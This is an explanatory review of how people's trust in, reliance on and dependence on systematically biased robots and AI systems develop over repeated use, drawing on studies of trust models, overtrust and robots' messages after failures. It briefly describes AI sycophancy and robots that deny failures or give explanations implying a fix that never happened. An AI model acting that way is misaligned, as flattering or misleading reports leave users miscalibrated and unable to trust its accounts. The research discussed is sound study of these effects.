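# Long-Term Effects of Interacting with Systematically Biased Robots and AI Systems

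## What a systematically biased agent is and what can happen to its users

A robot or AI system is systematically biased when its errors are consistently in the same direction. A simple example of such bias is a scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy, and a more harmful one is a hiring program that gives lower scores to one group of applicants. Most research on these errors aims to find and remove them. A smaller body of research in human factors, psychology and robotics examines how they affect people who regularly work with a biased agent, take its advice or talk with it.

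In a recent example from the United States, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for school buses in the autumn of 2025, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo's filing with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. A car waiting at a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus, and a feature meant to keep it out of the way of buses then moved it forward. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had updated all the cars by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. A year later the regulator opened a query into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens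 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

One of the later incidents also involved a person's judgement. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nothing in the report links the assistant's mistake to the cars' earlier ones, but the job illustrates the problem. Shift after shift, someone supervises a machine that tends to go wrong in one particular way. That person may learn to allow for the error, give up on the machine, start making the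 same error, or come to depend on the machine anyway.

### Bias and noise

Suppose a robot estimates the weight of parcels. For each parcel $i$ the error $e_i$ is the robot's estimate minus the true weight, so it is positive when the robot guesses too heavy. Over $n$ parcels the bias is the average signed error:

$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_i$

Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average:

$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (e_i - b)^2}$

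The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the link between the two in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*: the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, $b^2 + s^2$. To see why, write each error as $b + (e_i - b)$ and square it. The cross term drops out of the sum, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. (Kahneman is mostly interested in noise between people, such as judges who give different sentences for the same crime. Here the scatter is in one machine's output.)

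If two robots each weigh four parcels, one might be off by +2 kilograms every time and the other by +2, −2, +2 and −2. Both have a mean squared error of 4, so they are equally accurate by that measure. A user can remove the first robot's error by subtracting two kilograms from every reading, but no fixed correction helps with the second. The JCGM, the joint international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, similarly distinguishes systematic from random error. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably, and notes that a correction can compensate for it once it is known. Random error is the unpredictable part, and the JCGM says people generally assume its average is zero.

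A user can't see the bias $b$ directly and has to estimate it from a run of errors. The average of $n$ errors is uncertain by roughly $s/\sqrt{n}$. With a bias of 2 kilograms and noise of 4, the uncertainty after four parcels is as large as the bias. After sixteen it is half as large, and the bias begins to stand out. This assumes that somebody tells the user the true weight each time. Researchers call this ground-truth feedback, and many real jobs don't provide it.

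An overall average can also hide a bias. If the robot guesses two kilograms too high for dark parcels and two too low for pale ones, an even mix gives $b = 0$, so it makes sense to compute bias separately for each kind of case. Waymo's citation count can also mislead, because it could only show errors in one direction. A car that waits too long behind a bus gets no citation. The software fault that Waymo described is better evidence of bias than the count.

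### Four kinds of bias

The simplest kind of systematic bias is making the same error on certain cases. For example, a sorting robot at a recycling plant might always put clear plastic bottles in with the glass but sort everything else correctly. Such errors are usually accidental, though some researchers have deliberately given robots human-like biases.

A warning system can be biased by where its threshold is set. An alarm typically computes a score and sounds when the score passes a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the alarm miss fewer real problems but give more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the two kinds of bias. Thirty-two students steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, over 80 trials of 30 seconds each. One group had an aid that gave 32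 false alarms and no misses, and another had an aid with 32 misses and no false alarms. Both aids were 60 percent accurate, but if a false alarm counts as +1 and a miss as −1, the first had a bias of +0.4 per trial and the second −0.4.

Students with the false-alarm aid were worse at telling real failures from normal readings. They scored 2.04 on a standard measure of sensitivity, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for students with no aid. They also steered worse than students with a perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. This happened even though the experimenters had told them beforehand which way the aid would err, and a green or red flash after every trial showed whether they had responded correctly. The groups had only about eight people each, but the result suggests that a bias can do harm even when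 users know about it.

An alarm's threshold can be badly placed even when its sensors are good. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often forget how rare the target event is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and the alarm catches it but also sounds on one percent of the checks where nothing is wrong, the operator hears roughly ten false alarms for each true one.

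Bias can also take the form of unequal treatment of people, as when a risk score runs too high for one group and too low for another. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, discuss programs that predict whether a convicted person will offend again, in which investigators have reported systematic racial bias. They define bias as deviation from a standard, so whether a system is biased depends on the standard chosen. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased for Pittsburgh and biased for the country. Developers of a health-care program may train it on data that differ from present facts to avoid perpetuating an unjust allocation. That program is statistically biased but, if the developers are right about justice, not morally biased. Unequal treatment also complicates research on users, because the judge who reads a risk score is not the person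 wronged by it and may have little occasion to notice the bias.

Finally, an agent can be slanted toward an opinion or toward the user. An assistant that keeps supplying arguments for one side of a tax debate may state nothing false, so its slant can only be measured against a standard of balance, and people will disagree about that standard. Slant toward the user includes sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. This slant can average out to zero across users with opposite views, even though it steadily pushes each user in one direction.

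### Trust, reliance and dependence

Much of the field uses the definition of trust from a 2004 review, Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to the result. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output, however the person feels about it. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology. Experience shapes beliefs about the machine, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

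People's reliance on a machine often doesn't match their trust in it. A worker beside the sorting robot knows about the robot's problem with plastic bottles and thinks poorly of it. But the belt brings an item every two seconds and checking one takes her five, so she relies on the robot almost entirely. A colleague thinks the robot is excellent but never starts it for small loads, because setting it up takes longer than sorting by hand. Lee and See identify lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation as reasons for this mismatch, along with workload and people's confidence in their own ability.

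The same gap between trust and reliance appears in experiments. In the online study *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023), making people wait longer for a task partner lowered both their trust in it and their reliance on it. Varying how human-like the partner was changed people's trust but not their reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

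Some sociologists would not use the word "trust" for robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument that trust between people involves mutual obligations and the possibility of betrayal. On this view, a robot can disappoint but not betray, so roboticists who think they are studying trust may be studying reliance. The paper also explores whether sociology and robotics could share a broader sense of trust. The objection is fair against treating a robot as a friend who has let someone down, but weaker against trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires only an expectation.

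Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine, or reliance on it, matches how good the machine is at the task. Overtrust means trusting or using the machine beyond what it can do, and distrust is the opposite error. Biased agents complicate calibration in a way that noisy ones don't. If ten of every hundred items on a conveyor belt are clear plastic, a biased robot might sort those ten wrongly and the rest correctly. A worker who expects it to be right nine times in ten on every item is calibrated on average, but she trusts it far too much with clear plastic and slightly too little with everything else. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies with what the machine is doing. If the robot instead missorted a random tenth of all items, expecting it to be right nine times in ten on every item would be the best anyone could do.

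Parasuraman and Riley supply the standard terms for the ways people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Overtrust often leads to misuse, but the worker at the belt misuses her robot without overtrusting it, and whoever set the belt's speed is more responsible for that than she is.

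Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up because a skill has faded, a habit has formed or the person has grown attached. Older papers, including one by Dixon and colleagues, use the word for any use of an aid, so they don't distinguish dependence from ordinary use. Heavy use alone doesn't establish dependence. To test for it, researchers have to take the machine away, or offer a better one, and see whether the person has trouble giving up the original.

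### Four outcomes of repeated contact

After long enough beside the robot, the worker may learn to correct for its bias by pulling out the plastic bottles and letting the rest go by. This is usually the best result, and it seems to happen in practice. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a study of logistics professionals who came to anticipate an imperfect planning system's suggestions and adjusted them slightly where needed.

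She may instead abandon the robot over its one recurring fault and sort by hand. Whether that is sensible depends on how well she sorts. The robot makes ten errors per hundred items, so switching it off reduces errors if she makes five but increases them if she makes fifteen. The students with the false-alarm aid in the 2006 experiment would have detected failures better without it.

The user may instead adopt the robot's bias and begin to put clear plastic with the glass herself, perhaps because she learned the job by watching the robot. Her errors coincide with the robot's while it is running, so the change is nearly invisible until the robot is off and her own choices still lean the same way. This effect is called carry-over, though some papers call it inheritance or transmission.

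The remaining possibility is that she depends on the machine. Even if she knows all about the plastic bottles, she may be unable to keep up without it or unwilling to work without it.

These outcomes can overlap. A person might correct for the agent's bias about plastic and, over the same months, become worse at sorting everything else. The outcomes also require different measurements. A trust questionnaire does not detect carry-over or loss of skill, so when a study does not report one of these outcomes, the most likely reason is that nobody tested for it.

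### How long is "long term"?

Researchers use "long-term" for anything from a few dozen trials to several years. A study's duration limits what it can find, sometimes more than researchers acknowledge.

Tabatabaei and colleagues ran a short experiment in which 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm in about half an hour. The robot failed on three of the puzzles, in the same way each time for 18 people and in three different ways for the other 36. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Whether the later failures repeated or varied made no significant difference to trust, although the paper's abstract suggests that it did. After the second failure, people thought the robot with varied failures was less intelligent than the one that repeated the same failure, but this difference was gone after the third. Three failures give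 a person little chance to learn a pattern, so the lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence about what would happen after three hundred. The paper also cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people met a small humanoid robot over several sessions and reported rising trust even though its error rate stayed constant. The two results don't contradict each other, because the robots and tasks differ, but someone who knew only the first would probably have predicted the second wrongly.

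A single session can show a drop in trust, a learned correction, or a bias that carries over into the next few minutes, but skills fade and attachments form too slowly for one session to show. Studies over several days or weeks can test whether a correction survives a break. Learning much about dependence takes months or years of use, and the machine itself tends to change over that time. The Waymo fault, for example, came with a software release that the company had replaced about two months after deploying it widely. Such changes can make a learned correction wrong. A person who has learned to subtract two kilograms from a robot's readings will at first get weights that are two kilograms too low after the robot is repaired.

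A long study that surveys only the people still using a machine after a year leaves out those who gave up on it in the first month. It will therefore miss most of the abandonment and probably make the machine look better than it is.

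## How trust in a robot builds up and breaks down over repeated use

Each time people see how well a robot performed, they have a reason to revise their trust in it. Researchers long measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. But a person who gives a single rating of 6 out of 10 could be either gaining or losing trust. In a smaller number of studies, participants rate their trust after every trial, and researchers have used such ratings to build fairly simple equations for how trust changes. These equations help explain how someone can have a reasonable overall level of trust in a biased robot without having noticed the bias.

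### Trust carries over from one trial to the next

Much of this work goes back to an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed.

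Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, print the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings:

$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1 P_t + A_1\phi_2 P_{t-1} + A_2 F_t + A_2\phi_3 F_{t-1} + a_t$

$T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $P_t$ is how well the plant performed, $F_t$ stands for a fault and $a_t$ is random variation. $A_1$ and $A_2$ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The three $\phi$ terms set how much the previous trial still affects it.

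To see what $\phi_1$ does, suppose with invented numbers that it is 0.7, that a fault takes 2 points off trust, and that the other carry-over terms are zero. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points down on that trial, then 1.4, about 1, and 0.7 points down on the next three, even though the pump is working again. If the fault is permanent, each trial takes off another 2 points while 30 percent of the accumulated loss fades, so the loss levels off at $2/(1-0.7)$, or about 6.7 points. Lee and Moray's pump failed on one trial one day and on every trial another day. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation behind this work, reports that the effects of both kinds of fault were spread over several trials.

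Whether people used the automatic controls depended both on their trust in the controls and on how well they thought they could do the job by hand. In Lee's later experiments, a similar model with trust, self-confidence and each person's own leaning as inputs accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers.

Dekarske and colleagues question whether the ratings measured trust. The instructions told participants to judge the plant's predictability and dependability along with their trust, which may have led them to rate its performance rather than their trust in it.

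Their own experiment happens to include a systematic bias. Eighty people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent, over 63 trials of 20 seconds in one online session. The agent reported 100, 50 or 20 percent of the circles it had found, depending on its colour, so two of the three agents always undercounted. Participants saw the true total after each trial, and anyone who worked out the fraction could have scaled the agent's number back up. An earlier analysis by Dekarske and Joshi nonetheless found that trust rose and fell with the fraction reported. Such trust is a sensible judgement of the agent's quality but a poor guide to how useful the agent is to someone who knows its bias.

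### Failures count for more than successes

Yang and colleagues measured how much a single success or failure changes trust in an automated aid. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then saw whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. The session took about half an hour.

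A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time gives only 2.3 correct recommendations for each wrong one, and trust in that aid ended at 57, compared with 74 and 82 for the more reliable aids. An aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how much a single recommendation changed trust, so trust in the least reliable aid ended lower because it was wrong more often.

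The aid's mistakes also reduced trust more when people followed them. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people had picked the right picture and then switched to the aid's wrong one, but by 3.7 when they kept their right answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people judge an error more harshly when it ends badly. Similarly, trust rose by 1.9 points after good advice if the person's first pick was wrong, but by only 1.2 if it was right.

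A user who always catches a robot's recurring fault should lose less trust each time it occurs. That seems reasonable, since the fault no longer does her much harm. But a user who escapes harm by luck loses just as little trust.

Some results go the other way. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after an error-free block of work and rose after people experienced a failure, to the researchers' surprise. Expectations might explain this. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work arguing that people update trust by comparing what happened with what they expected, so a failure milder than they had feared could in principle raise it. This explanation of the robot-eyes result is a guess, but it is plausible that expectations affect how trust changes, and the simple equations leave them out.

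The original linear model also treats good and bad performance symmetrically. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) replace it with a model that switches between sets of linear rules, so trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. They estimated its parameters from ratings given by 51 people.

### Trust as a share of weighted successes

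Another way to build in the asymmetry is to treat trust as a tally. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted a model with three properties that earlier experiments had found: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually count for more than successes, and trust settles down with experience. They used the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, fix the curve's shape, and its average is

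$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $a$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $b$. The starting values of $a$ and $b$ represent what the person believed beforehand.

For example, a worker using the recycling robot that always puts clear plastic bottles in with the glass starts at $a = b = 2$, which gives a trust of 0.5. The robot sorts 45 items correctly and 5 incorrectly, and she counts each failure double. Then $a = 2 + 45 = 47$ and $b = 2 + 10 = 12$, so her trust is 47/59, or about 0.80. If she instead mistakes the five failures for successes, $a$ is 52 and $b$ is still 2, so her trust is 52/54, or about 0.96.

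If all five failures were clear plastic bottles, and there were no other bottles of that kind, she couldn't tell from either 0.80 or 0.96 that the robot fails on every one of them. To see that, she would have to keep two tallies. If each starts at $a = b = 2$, her trust is 2/14, or 0.14, for clear plastic and 47/49, or 0.96, for everything else. More experience doesn't help if she keeps a single tally, because it doesn't record what kind of item the robot got wrong.

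With a robot of constant reliability $r$, trust in this model eventually settles at

$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f}$

For the recycling robot, trust settles at $0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)$, or about 0.82. It settles because each new event is added to a larger total and so changes trust less. A failure on the first item would lower the worker's trust from 0.50 to 0.33, while a first failure after 45 successes would lower it only from 0.96 to 0.92.

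This tally depends only on totals, so five failures at the start have the same effect as five at the end. In Lee and Moray's equation, the influence of old events fades at a rate set by $\phi_1$, so the equation can adjust when a robot gets worse or is repaired. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability stays constant and the user sees the outcome of each task immediately.

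Where those assumptions hold, the tally predicts ratings well. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials in about an hour. The model used each person's first ten ratings and then one in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model adapted to the same information. It did not fit some people whose trust swung up and down throughout, or four people who reported almost no trust from start to finish. Outside a laboratory, people like those four would probably have stopped using the drones.

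### Checking less as trust rises

The worker who missed the five failures may have missed them because she trusted the machine. Researchers in this field use "complacency" to mean checking a machine less because it has worked so far. Lee found the opposite in the pasteurization plant, where operators looked more often at automation they did not trust.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tracked how much people trusted a robot and whether they checked on it. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with videos and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat died if the participant took the jungle trip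 on all three days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (three failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | n/a | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Sixty-four of the 110 cats died. People would have caught the fault in time by checking every other day, and they checked nearly that often in the first week.

Before the trip, half the participants watched a video in which the robot failed at a feeding, and the other half watched it succeed. Starting trust was 3.5 after the bad video and 6.5 after the good one, but after one week of successful feedings the gap had narrowed to 6.8 versus 7.6. Cat deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. Good and bad customer reviews made even less difference than the videos. We'd expect this from the tally, since a video affects only the starting values and daily experience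 soon outweighs them. The result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to protect users with an initial warning.

Did these people overtrust the robot? After three flawless weeks, the evidence in front of them supported a high rating. What they arguably got wrong was how much to stake on it when checking cost one jungle trip and not checking could cost the cat. The collapse in week four also suggests that the stakes affect the size of a loss of trust. With the weights from the recycling example, 25 good days and 3 bad ones would lower trust only from 0.93 to 0.77, whereas the participants' ratings fell by more than half. (The cat was imaginary, which may have made people more careless than they would be at home. They reported that they had acted much as they would in reality, and pet owners lost about as many cats as everyone else.)

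The tally can also be extended to include complacency. Suppose the worker checks a fraction $c$ of the recycling robot's items and counts every unchecked item as a success. With the robot right nine times in ten and failures counted double, her trust settles at

$\frac{1 - 0.1c}{1 + 0.1c}$

Her trust is 0.82 if she checks everything, 0.90 if she checks half, and 0.98 if she checks a tenth. Higher trust gives her a reason to check less, which raises her trust further, although the robot hasn't changed. She could avoid this by ignoring unchecked items, which give no evidence either way. Whether people do this is harder to say, but it affects what happens when nobody tells them the right answer.

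How well people cope when a reliable aid fails depends on how it fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose problems in a simulated process-control system with a decision aid that gave correct advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave either no advice or wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which they attribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence.

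A robot with a systematic bias usually keeps giving answers when it is wrong, which is more harmful than stopping. If the recycling robot stopped at each clear bottle and waited, the worker would lose time but would know where the problem was. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. This helps if the aid's confidence drops on the cases it gets wrong, but a robot trained on mislabelled bottles may classify them as glass with high confidence.

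### Following a robot that has just failed

In most of the experiments above, people who saw a failure at least lowered their trust. But *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that people relied on a physical robot they had good reason to doubt. The robot guided participants to a meeting room before a staged fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier.

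The details make this more striking. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot's mistakes had included going into the wrong room and circling twice. When participants opened the door onto the smoke, the robot pointed them toward an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had come in by. The researchers also tried other versions, for a total of 42 volunteers. In some, an experimenter told people beforehand that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette had expected some people to follow but not all of them, he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

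The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But volunteers in a university study may also follow a robot for reasons unrelated to trust, such as doubting that the fire is real or thinking that the study requires them to follow it. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites research in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in a scientific experiment. The emergency study is therefore good evidence of how participants relied on the robot in that building on that day, but weaker evidence of what they believed.

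Simulations have given nearly the opposite result. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people steered through an office on a computer screen, following a robot that first led them in a figure eight around some cubicles. When an alarm went off and a crowd of animated figures ran the other way, only 12 percent followed the robot. Because this version both took place on a screen and added a crowd, it's unclear which change made people less willing to follow. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that results from simulated emergencies need support from experiments with real robots. Wagner worked on both studies.

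Neither experiment shows how people would respond to a robot they had used for a long time. The participants had known the robot for only minutes, and most of its errors came before the emergency, when they had little consequence. Someone who had watched the robot take the same wrong turn every morning for a year might behave quite differently.

### Stored goodwill

People who work together for a long time often forgive each other's mistakes. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* that something similar happens with robots. They describe relationship equity, an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between two parties and helps predict whether the relationship will last. A robot that has built up goodwill would lose less trust after a given failure than one that has not.

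The tally already includes an effect like this, because each failure matters less after a long record of success. Relationship equity is more general, since goodwill could also come from politeness, apologies or pleasant conversation, none of which is evidence that the robot is good at its job. Forgiving an occasional failure is sensible when the goodwill comes from the robot's record, but if it comes from the robot's manners, users may keep forgiving a fault that they ought to act on.

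It's also unclear whether friendliness builds a reserve of goodwill. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which a mechanical-looking robot made errors on a task, either with or without a getting-to-know-you conversation beforehand. People trusted the robot less if they had had the conversation. The explanation offered is that human-like talk raises expectations, so the errors disappoint people more. The encounter was short, and goodwill built over months might work differently, but the result is evidence against the idea that a robot can earn forgiveness by chatting first.

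de Visser and colleagues also distinguish two ways to correct badly calibrated trust. Repair raises trust that is too low, and dampening lowers trust that is too high. Most of the experiments on what a robot should do after a mistake are about repair.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot's apologies in two tasks inspired by construction work. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall or counted the bricks left in storage. After a success, the robot showed a glad face and gave a brief confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. People regained 44 percent of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38 percent in the counting task. Trust recovered mostly on questions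 about interaction and communication and only partly on competence, so people seem to have given the robot credit for apologizing while still having some doubts about its work.

A robot that admits its errors may lose the benefit of doing so if it keeps making them. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84 percent of participants reported more trust when a robot admitted its errors. But trust scores after the experiment were high only among people who had encountered two errors or fewer, and had shifted downward among those who had encountered five or more, a number that a systematically biased robot will eventually reach.

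Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four messages a robot might give after a failure, over a longer run of trials. In an online hospital game lasting about an hour, each person made 60 deliveries of medicine, either letting a robot work alone or steering it by hand. The robot had a 75% chance of success on its own. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers fitted a model in which trust is always either high or low, and estimated how often each event moved people from one state to the other.

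| After a failure, the robot gave | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| a denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| a short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| an apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust but did not help regain it. A long explanation was the best message for regaining trust, but a successful delivery worked better, with a 0.21 chance of turning low trust into high. These estimates come from pooled data on only 16 people, so the smaller differences may not hold up.

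*Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop*, however, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that, after a failure of competence, an apology that accepts responsibility restores more trust than one that blames something else. This finding is consistent with the delivery results if blaming something else works only on people who still trust the robot.

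The scoring in the delivery game makes it possible to ask whether the trust was worth keeping. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and a delivery by hand always earned 30. With a success rate of 0.75, sending the robot earned on average

$0.75 \times 50 - 0.25 \times 100 = 12.5$

points. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 percent of the time to match delivery by hand. So people who wanted the highest score, as the instructions asked, should have done every delivery themselves. Those in the high-trust state sent the robot on all of the simple deliveries and 91 percent of the complex ones. Those in the low-trust state sent it about half the time, which was closer to the best policy. (Some may have accepted a lower score to avoid the bother of steering.) A message that kept trust high therefore kept people making the worse choice, and the denial was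 the most effective at it.

In one of the long explanations, the robot blamed a smudged camera and said a member of staff had cleaned it, so the mistake wouldn't happen again. But the success rate stayed at 0.75 whatever the message. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so users couldn't check whether a robot had kept its promise. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against deceptive denials, but an honest-sounding explanation can also mislead if nothing has been fixed.

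An explanation doesn't need much content to change what people do. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, 12 percent of people followed the robot when it gave no message and 25 percent when it invited them to follow "because I am a robot", but that increase was not statistically significant. The share rose significantly, to 44 percent, when the robot's reason was that it knew the closest exit, even though the two exits were equally far away and the robot had just led everyone in a figure eight.

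In these experiments, a message could restore trust or reliance without the robot getting any better. To restore calibration, a message would have to tell people where the robot fails. If the recycling robot announced that it cannot tell clear plastic from glass, the worker could lower her trust for clear bottles (dampening) and raise it for everything else (repair). To find out whether this works, researchers would have to record how often people check each kind of item before and after the message, because an average trust score could stay the same while the worker's decisions improved. *The Belief Update Gate* cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, especially over repeated interactions.

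## Whether people learn to correct for an error that repeats

Someone who weighs parcels with a robot can subtract a constant error from its readings but not a random one. If she sees some true weights, notices the pattern and corrects for it, she should get more accurate weights with a biased robot than with an equally inaccurate noisy one.

She could also, more simply, average the robot's reading with her own estimate. Suppose her estimate is exactly right and the robot always reads 5 kilograms too heavy. Her average is then 2.5 kilograms too heavy every time, and after 100 parcels the total is 250 kilograms too high. If the robot is instead off by 5 kilograms in a random direction, her average is still off by 2.5 kilograms per parcel, but the errors mostly cancel in the total.

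More generally, suppose she gives the robot a constant weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and gives her own estimate the rest. If the robot has a bias of $b$ and no noise, and her estimates have noise $s$ and no bias, then the mean squared error of her final answers is

$(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2 b^2$

When $s$ and $b$ are both 5, the best constant weight is one half, which gives an error of 12.5, compared with 25 for the user or the robot alone. Averaging is therefore a decent policy for a user who doesn't know which way the robot errs. Because it helps, she may never look for a better one, such as subtracting the bias, which would bring the error down to zero.

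Relying on the robot to the same degree every time also ignores differences between cases. If the robot's estimates are exact for boxes but 5 kilograms too high for sacks, a user who always averages them with her own adds her own error for boxes and keeps half the robot's error for sacks.

### A pump that delivers ten percent too much

The best-known comparison of constant and variable errors is Muir and Moray's (1996) *Trust in automation. Part II*, in which operators controlled a simulated pasteurization plant like the one in Lee and Moray's experiment. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they didn't.

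Jieun Lee (2020, not the Lee of the 1992 work), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice with students in Japan. Operators either typed in a flow rate for the pump or left it on automatic. In some plants the pump delivered 10 percent more than the operator requested. In others the amount varied randomly around the request, with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The display could also be accurate, 10 percent too high or randomly wrong, which made nine plants. In the first replication, each person trained for about ten sessions and then ran every plant four times.

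A standard deviation of 2 percent means a typical error of about 1.6 percent, so the constant error was roughly six times as large as the variable one. According to Lee, the operators in the original experiment still trusted the pump more when the error was constant, and their trust grew with experience only in that case. This makes sense if people can tolerate an error they know how to correct for, for example by asking for 20 litres a second when they want 22.

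The original finding came from six male engineering students, though, and neither replication reproduced it. Lee analysed data from nine people in the first replication and ten in the second, and the kind of pump fault had no significant effect on overall trust in either. In the first, trust grew over the four runs with the variable fault but not with the constant one, the reverse of the original result. A randomly wrong display did reduce trust, from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale.

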